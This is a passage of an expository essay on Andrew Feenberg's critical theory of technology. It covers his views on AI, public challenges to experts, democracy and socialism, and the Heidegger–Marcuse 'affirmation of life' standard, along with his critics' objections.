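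In his discussion of artificial intelligence, Feenberg mainly objects to the idea that people are a kind of computer, which he thinks prepares them to accept being managed like one. He does not object to useful programs, and he expected them to keep improving. He relies on *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, in which Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores drew on Heidegger to argue that people deal with the world practically before they represent it as a set of facts. A program that manipulates symbols does not deal with the world in this practical way. Winograd and Flores concluded that computers are "machines for acting in language", and that designers should build them to help people communicate instead of trying to imitate thought.

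Winograd and Flores's criticism has proved a poor forecast of what machines could do. Feenberg wrote in 2002 that neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following explicit rules, were still at an early stage and had made far less progress than their supporters had promised. By late 2026, neural networks hold conversations, write large programs and prove new mathematical theorems. Winograd and Flores's criticism applied to the rule-based systems of their day and did not set a limit for machines in general.

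This weakens Hirschhorn's argument most. He gave workers a larger role because machines could not handle their own breakdowns, and that reason loses force as machines become able to diagnose and repair faults. The case for giving workers a say then has to rest on their interest in how they work and live, which is a stronger basis. Feenberg had also seen "emancipatory implications" in the idea of systems that organize themselves without a controller above them, and he thought the human brain resembled a neural network more than an ordinary computer. Neural networks have since outperformed rival approaches, but a few large companies control the most powerful ones. Evidently, we can infer little about who will govern a technology from its internal structure.

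His question about control and communication does not depend on machines being limited in what they can do, but control and communication are harder to separate than he supposed. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg complains that a few corporations have taken over much of the Internet and designed its main platforms to harvest personal data. The more people communicate on these platforms, the more data the platforms collect.

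### When the public is wrong

Popular pressure can be mistaken, and interested parties can manufacture it. Tina Sikka has raised this problem for Feenberg's theory with the case of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many people demanded as a treatment for Covid-19 and that proved useless against it. The example is awkward for the theory because it closely resembles the AIDS case. In both, frightened people wanted a drug that the medical authorities were withholding and accused the authorities of ignoring their needs.

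Feenberg accepts that publics make bad decisions, and gives the anti-vaccination movement as an example. In an interview published with McCarthy in 2023, he says that some people profit from deceiving the public, and he is impatient with scholars who think it elitist to say so. He recommends treating science as a craft. Scientists, like plumbers, learn skills that others in the trade can check, and outsiders have good reason to trust work that passes unless somebody has a financial interest in the result. But people who live with a product also learn things that its makers do not know. Feenberg cites Plato's remark that the user of a thing, rather than its maker, really knows it.

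He also argues that ongoing controversies make the public's record of intervention look worse than it is, because people forget the successes. City dwellers demanded cleaner air, and the car industry resisted until legislation forced it to act. Pollution control is now part of automotive engineering, so nobody needs to protest for it and few remember that anybody did. Opponents of vaccination will never persuade the medical profession to adopt their ideas, so their protest continues and remains visible.

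This is a good reply to the claim that the public is usually wrong, but it is less help in deciding about a new demand. Feenberg says that a challenge to experts should uncover "actual problems capable of solution", but people often learn only afterwards whether it has done so. The test also depends heavily on the experts' own judgment, since a demand counts as valid once it enters their textbooks. In the two drug cases, one can at least separate what the patients knew from what they did not. AIDS patients knew firsthand what it was like to be dying and excluded from research, but neither they nor the people who wanted hydroxychloroquine could tell from experience whether a drug worked.

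### Who decides between publics

Publics also disagree with one another. The 2022 chapter argues that Feenberg, having rejected Habermas in theory, returns to him in practice by trusting that reasonable groups will listen to each other and reach agreement. Once an excluded group gains influence, it may exclude others just as the experts did. The chapter draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is permanent and that a healthy democracy makes room for it. In her view, opponents should recognize each other as legitimate and continue to fight. In one example, which the chapter takes from other scholars, Greenpeace and Shell should seek conflict with each other and regard a final settlement as bad news.

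They apply this to AI ethics, which they say has long focused on general principles such as transparency and privacy. In their view, even efforts to include marginalized people can absorb criticism without changing anything. They want a politics in which people can openly question whether and why societies should develop AI systems.

Feenberg has also faced the opposite complaint, that political conflict is the wrong model for technology. In *Critical Constructivism* he answers that protest is often needed to make experts listen, but that the best outcome is a new design that gives both sides what they want, rather than victory or compromise. His example is the electric car, which combines the demands of environmentalists and commuters. It reconciles commuters with people who want cleaner exhaust, but does nothing for people who want fewer cars and more room for buses. A city still has to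 choose between their demands and those of drivers.

The agonistic alternative does not settle such choices either. Its defenders admit that a large company can outlast its opponents by having more money, and that someone eventually has to build something that will suit some people and exclude others. They suggest giving all sides equal resources and reopening decisions in repeated rounds of design, but both proposals would need institutions to carry them out.

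Feenberg is hesitant about giving democratic rationalization a formal place in institutions. In his 1999 book *Questioning Technology*, he proposed reviving collegial forms of administration, in which skilled subordinates keep some autonomy and advise those in charge, to create regular openings for democratic rationalization. In the McCarthy and Feenberg interview, he doubts that such interventions should have a formal place, because technical work is too specialized and takes too long. He expects the public to act mainly through protests, lawsuits and boycotts. These methods favor groups that are already organized or have money. AIDS patients had the gay rights movement behind them, but people with equally serious complaints and no such network may never get a hearing.

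### Local victories and socialism

In the 1992 essay, Feenberg wrote that he was inclined to call his position socialist. Socialists had long held that industry ignored the lives and dignity of workers, and he extended the complaint to patients, users, neighbors and nature. *Transforming Technology* treats capitalism and socialism as ends of a continuum, so a society can move toward socialism through many changes in its technical codes, without a revolution. Graeme Kirkpatrick's *Technical politics* (2020) accordingly places Feenberg between reforming particular practices democratically and changing a whole civilization.

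The obvious doubt is whether the first ever leads to the second. The Minitel made its owner richer. The 2022 chapter adds that Facebook, after much criticism, introduced fifty gender options in 2014, which pleased many users and gave the company more data about them. On this view, capitalism benefits from the criticism it receives.

Feenberg replies that each new constraint on business reduces management's operational autonomy to some degree, and that if this went on long enough it would produce a truly democratic technical system. But his own examples show that such gains can also be reversed. He writes that teachers had a real voice in running schools until administrators began to govern by test scores and rankings, and that the Internet was more open before large companies dominated it.

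By 2023 Feenberg no longer claimed that the smaller changes would be enough. He told McCarthy that socialism is "not a live option today" and that he saw no way for things to improve without much stronger public input and much weaker capitalist institutions. He argued that climate change had made the problem urgent, because firms discount the future too heavily to be left in charge of the most important investment decisions. He admitted that nobody has a model for another form of modern society. He recalled the computer network that the British systems theorist Stafford Beer built in the 1970s to link planners and companies in Salvador Allende's Chile. He said he thinks about such things as a possible solution, "but I don't know how to devise an alternative."

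## By what standard is a redesigned technology better?

If every design reflects somebody's values, so does every redesign, and reformers have to explain why their values are better than those they want to replace. An employer who installs software to watch the staff has changed a technical code, just as Congress did when it made boilers safer. Feenberg's account of design explains both changes but does not establish which is the improvement. Majority support cannot settle this, because publics disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong. In *Heidegger and Marcuse* (2005), Feenberg looks for a standard in the ancient Greek idea of craft, which Marcuse learned from his teacher, Martin Heidegger.

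### Work with a purpose of its own

Feenberg (2022), in *A New Concept of Reason?*, uses Plato's example of medicine to explain techne, the Greek word for craft knowledge. A doctor has a techne because he knows what health is and works toward it, whereas a cook can please the body while only pretending to do it good. Knowing a craft therefore includes knowing its proper purpose. Modern technical knowledge doesn't include a purpose in this way, so a pharmacology textbook is equally useful to a doctor and a poisoner.

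Heidegger argued that Greek philosophers extended this model from craft to everything that exists. A potter has the shape of the jug in mind before he touches the clay. The Greeks thought that an oak or a human life likewise has a proper form, its essence, which it may reach or fall short of. Ian Angus (2005), in *Walking on Two Legs*, adds that the Greeks did not know they had borrowed the idea from craft. They thought they were describing reality, so Socrates could argue that human conduct has a proper form too.

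Feenberg believes Heidegger saw this as a forerunner of his own early philosophy, which put practical dealings with things before detached observation. Heidegger called this practical involvement "being-in-the-world".

Scholars of Heidegger dispute this reading. Dahlstrom (2006), in *Comments on Andrew Feenberg's Heidegger and Marcuse*, cites a 1927 lecture course in which Heidegger asked whether it wasn't unbearably one-sided to interpret everything as produced. Feenberg (2006), in *Reply to Dahlstrom and Scharff*, answers that the question was rhetorical, since Heidegger went on to defend the model, arguing that anyone who makes a thing must also understand its material, which nobody made. Feenberg admits that his argument fails if production never mattered to Heidegger. But only his history of ideas would fail, because a standard drawn from craft could be sound even if Heidegger had never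 approved of it.

### What Marcuse kept

Marcuse wrote a study of Hegel under Heidegger in 1930. In it, a thing's essence is what it could still become in history, and people realize such possibilities, including their own, through labor. The form that guides the work is therefore historical, unlike Plato's eternal forms.

Heidegger declared his support for Hitler in 1933, and Marcuse went into exile. After the war Marcuse urged him to recant publicly. Heidegger refused, and in 1948 they broke for good. Marcuse believed he was finished with Heidegger's philosophy too, but Feenberg argues that the craft model survived in Marcuse's later work, above all in his complaint that modern technology recognizes no purposes in things. For example, a logger who sees a tree only as timber has no reason to respect its growth more than a customer's wish for planks.

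Feenberg thinks modern people can't simply return to the Greeks' standard, because the Greeks projected their own customs onto the universe and we know too much history to do the same. Marcuse found a modern replacement in the affirmation of life. At the end of *One-Dimensional Man*, he proposed judging social and technical arrangements by whether they help people exercise and fulfill their capacities. He also drew on Freud's opposition between the life instincts and the drive toward destruction.

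Marcuse hoped people would come to perceive the world through this standard rather than apply it as a rule, much as a potter looking at a half-made jug sees at once what is wrong with it and corrects it. He thought the young radicals of the 1960s were beginning to see whole societies in this way, so that poverty or war struck them directly as life going wrong. He called this a "new sensibility" and described it as aesthetic, because it depended on the senses and the imagination, and because art had preserved a picture of how things might be. He hoped the same imagination would guide technical work in a free society.

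Feenberg's contribution is to connect the affirmation of life with technical codes. In the 2005 book he argues that every code serves life to some degree, within the limits of available knowledge and the ruling order. He also takes from Marcuse the idea that a value looks like mere sentiment only as long as technology excludes it. Opponents of environmental rules contrast "rational" technology with "emotional" concern for nature, but the contrast disappears once engineers design for that concern, as they did with car exhaust. Bad values enter machines in the same way, so the affirmation of life has to be the standard for telling good values from bad ones.

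### Was Heidegger a fatalist?

Heidegger's later writings on technology gave Feenberg no standard for judging whether a redesigned technology is better. They describe "enframing", a way of encountering everything, including people, as a resource to put in order and use. Heidegger did not think that anyone had chosen this outlook or that political reform could end it, and he said that "only a god can save us".

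Feenberg objects that this leaves people with nothing to do. He also doubts that Heidegger's critique can distinguish one technology from another. In a notorious passage, Heidegger compared the Holocaust with industrial farming. Feenberg does not accuse him of thinking them morally equal, but asks what distinctions a critic can still make after condemning technology for storing up and mobilizing energy and materials, which a safe boiler does as much as a dangerous one.

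Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, replied to an earlier version of this criticism that Feenberg made in *Questioning Technology*. He argues that Feenberg exaggerates Heidegger's fatalism. Enframing is a "destiny" in Heidegger's sense, the way the world currently makes sense to people, but not an inescapable fate. Heidegger hoped for a new beginning in which people would stop treating everything as a resource.

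Thomson also defends the attitude Heidegger recommended, *Gelassenheit* or "releasement", which Feenberg had described as passive. Releasement means using devices while remaining free to let them go. Thomson's example is the Amish, some of whom leave their cell phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls don't interrupt life at home. They may try a device for years before deciding whether it holds the community together, and they have accepted high-tech electric barbecues but not cars.

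Thomson is right that Heidegger did not think enframing would last forever. But he also quotes Heidegger's statement that no commission of statesmen, scientists and technicians can "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age". Feenberg objects mainly to that claim, and Thomson's reply does not answer the objection. The Amish are better evidence for Feenberg than for Heidegger, since they direct their technology, one device at a time, by a standard they share. The freedom to let a device go is too crude as a general test of good technology, and Thomson concedes in a note that pacemakers and hearing aids are counterexamples.

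### Dahlstrom's hard cases

Dahlstrom's most damaging criticism is that the affirmation of life does not settle anything. He asks whether it forbids eating meat, abortion, transcontinental pipelines or atomic energy, and finds no answer in the book. Feenberg distinguishes violating nature from merely disturbing it, and says that the affirmation of life marks the difference. Dahlstrom thinks Feenberg is again promising a criterion without supplying one.

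Feenberg replies that the affirmation of life is a sensibility and a way of living, and "cannot be reduced to a set of principles". People already have intuitions about what helps life flourish, and he thinks philosophical justifications interpret these intuitions rather than ground them. He follows Hegel in holding that values exist in institutions, and adds with Marx that they also exist in economic and technical systems.

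This is a respectable general view of ethics. Few people oppose cruelty because they derived its wrongness from a principle. But Dahlstrom had picked four cases in which intuitions conflict, and Feenberg's reply discusses none of them. Someone who eats meat and someone who refuses to may both feel that they are affirming life. If the concept isn't based on principles, it is hard to see what reasons either could give the other.

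Dahlstrom also objects that aesthetics has displaced ethics. Feenberg had written that the New Left's sensibility was adequate to the "real horror and possibilities" of its time. Dahlstrom points out that calling something a horror already requires a standard. He asks whose sense of beauty is supposed to guide technology, and what would restrain the imagination once it had that role.

Feenberg agrees that beauty can be a dangerous guide, and cites the Italian Futurist Marinetti, who admired the blast of a flamethrower. He finds nothing like this in Marcuse, who identified the aesthetic with love of life. He does not reject ethics, but thinks that applying moral principles to the present world cannot supply a picture of a different technology, which somebody has to imagine and design.

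Feenberg's point about imagination is sound, since a rule against poisoning rivers does not tell an engineer what to build. But his point concerns how people find alternatives, and Dahlstrom was asking how they should judge them. Feenberg rules out the flamethrower by appealing to love of life, not to beauty, so the ethical judgment comes first, as Dahlstrom had said.

### Where the vision comes from

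Scharff makes a different criticism in *Feenberg on Marcuse*. He shares Feenberg's wish to start from lived experience, but thinks Feenberg abandons it when he asks what people should do and turns to a "concrete utopia" in which a liberated imagination guides technical practice. Scharff doubts that anyone living in the present technological world could have such a view of it. He thinks Heidegger was more hopeful than Feenberg allows, because Heidegger found clues in the unease people already feel when technology crowds out parts of their lives.

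Feenberg answers that Marcuse did not judge reality by an invented ideal. In *An Essay on Liberation*, the new sensibility grows out of tensions in the existing society, and people define their own potential through the movements in which they express their hopes. Feenberg suspects that later readers invented the hopeful Heidegger. When he first read Heidegger in the early 1960s, the only resistance most students knew of was "beatnik poetry, jazz and Zen", and Heidegger's despair suited the mood.

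This answer meets Scharff's objection better than Feenberg's earlier answer met Dahlstrom's. Feenberg's cases elsewhere begin with people who were suffering under an arrangement, such as AIDS patients excluded from drug trials, and who didn't need a utopia to see what was wrong. But the answer makes Dahlstrom's problem harder. If movements define human potential, someone still has to choose between movements. In the 2022 article, Feenberg says that Marcuse needs the affirmation of life to separate experiences with a genuine claim from those that spring from prejudice or destructive impulses. The standard that is supposed to come from experience is then also needed to decide which experiences count.

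### Two kinds of nature

Feenberg returned to these questions in *The Ruthless Critique of Everything Existing* (2023), a study of Marcuse's whole philosophy. The 2022 article comes from its last chapter, where Feenberg discusses Marcuse's demand for a new science, which Feenberg had long found implausible. That demand follows from the claim in *One-Dimensional Man* that the damage begins in pure science.

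Feenberg thinks Marcuse confused two kinds of nature. Scientific nature is what researchers can measure, while lived nature is what people encounter every day, such as a plant growing toward the light or a clean lake full of fish. Marcuse hoped to put the qualities of lived nature back into physics, which Feenberg considers impossible. For example, the formula "distance equals speed multiplied by time" leaves out the character of the road, and putting numbers into the formula does not restore it.

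Feenberg proposes translation instead, a term he finds in Marcuse, who took it from Simondon. A geographer's "source" of a river differs from the spring that a villager loves, but if people care about clean springs, scientists can include purity among the things they measure, using the same chemistry. Medicine already does this. A blood test produces a list of numbers, but doctors selected those measurements from millions of possible ones because they bear on health. That selection preserves the purpose Plato found in medicine. Feenberg therefore gives the affirmation of life the central place that Marcuse had given to art.

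The change also resolves a contradiction that Dahlstrom noticed. In the 2005 book, Feenberg called the gap between experience and science unbridgeable, then said that technology bridges it. He replied, briefly in 2006 and more fully in the later book, that no theory unites experience and science, but practice connects them whenever engineers turn a concern into a specification.

Angus, in a *Book Review* for the journal Logos, finds this reading of Marcuse convincing and agrees that nobody needs a new science. But he notes that Feenberg's version supports only the reform of technical systems and more respect for lived experience in public policy. This is less than the critique of everything that the book's title, a phrase from Marx, describes, or the entirely new world Marcuse had hoped for.

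Angus also wonders whether a society has potential in the same sense as living things, which were Marcuse's model. An acorn with soil and water becomes an oak, so we can say what would count as stunting it. Even nature does not always provide such a clear standard. A lake can support trout or a thick bloom of algae, and both are alive, but people prefer the trout for their own reasons. Health is an unusually favorable example for Feenberg because doctors and patients mostly agree on what it is.

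### Atomic energy as a test

Atomic energy, another case on Dahlstrom's list, is less favorable. In *Ecology and Critique of Modern Society* (1979), Marcuse includes "the proliferation of nuclear installations" among his examples of institutionalized destructiveness, alongside the growing military budget. Feenberg uses atomic energy to show how experience changes a technology's meaning. It once promised unlimited energy and freedom from natural limits, but after several serious accidents the public came to see it as a hidden danger. Feenberg says this change finished atomic power in the United States.

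Sympathetic readers of the 2023 book are less sure. Belu, in *Andrew Feenberg The Ruthless Critique of Everything Existing*, calls the public's turn against reactors a small revolution, but adds that most scientists now consider atomic energy a good alternative to fossil fuels and safer than it was in the 1950s. Angus even lists small reactors with wind power and personal computers among technologies that make different social relations possible. All these writers take Marcuse's concerns seriously but reach different conclusions.

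The affirmation of life gives planners some guidance. Besides the price of electricity, they would have to consider the homes and hospitals that a reactor supplies, the carbon it keeps out of the air, the risk of an accident, and the waste that later generations will have to guard. By this standard, it would also be wrong for an operator to save money on the reactor's containment. But the standard does not establish how to weigh a small chance of disaster near a few power stations against the steady harm of burning coal. Experience is a poor guide to that choice, because people remember reactor accidents but can rarely tell which deaths smoke caused.

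Feenberg could object that the question is badly put. He told Dahlstrom that the concept is useful for comparing technical codes, so one should ask which reactor to build and under whose control, rather than whether to accept atomic energy as such. This helps in easy cases. If two reactors cost the same and only one cools itself when the pumps fail, the affirmation of life favors that one, but so would almost any other standard. The original difficulty returns if the safer reactor costs so much that a country builds fewer reactors and burns more coal.

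Belu makes the same complaint in general terms. A technology that a technocrat regards as enhancing life may feel to a sustainable farmer like the domination of nature, and she finds that Marcuse's account does not always help decide who is right. Part of the reason may be that, as Angus observes, Marcuse's picture of human beings leaves out death and tragedy. Every way of supplying a country with electricity endangers some people, and Marcuse's standard provides no way to choose among the options.
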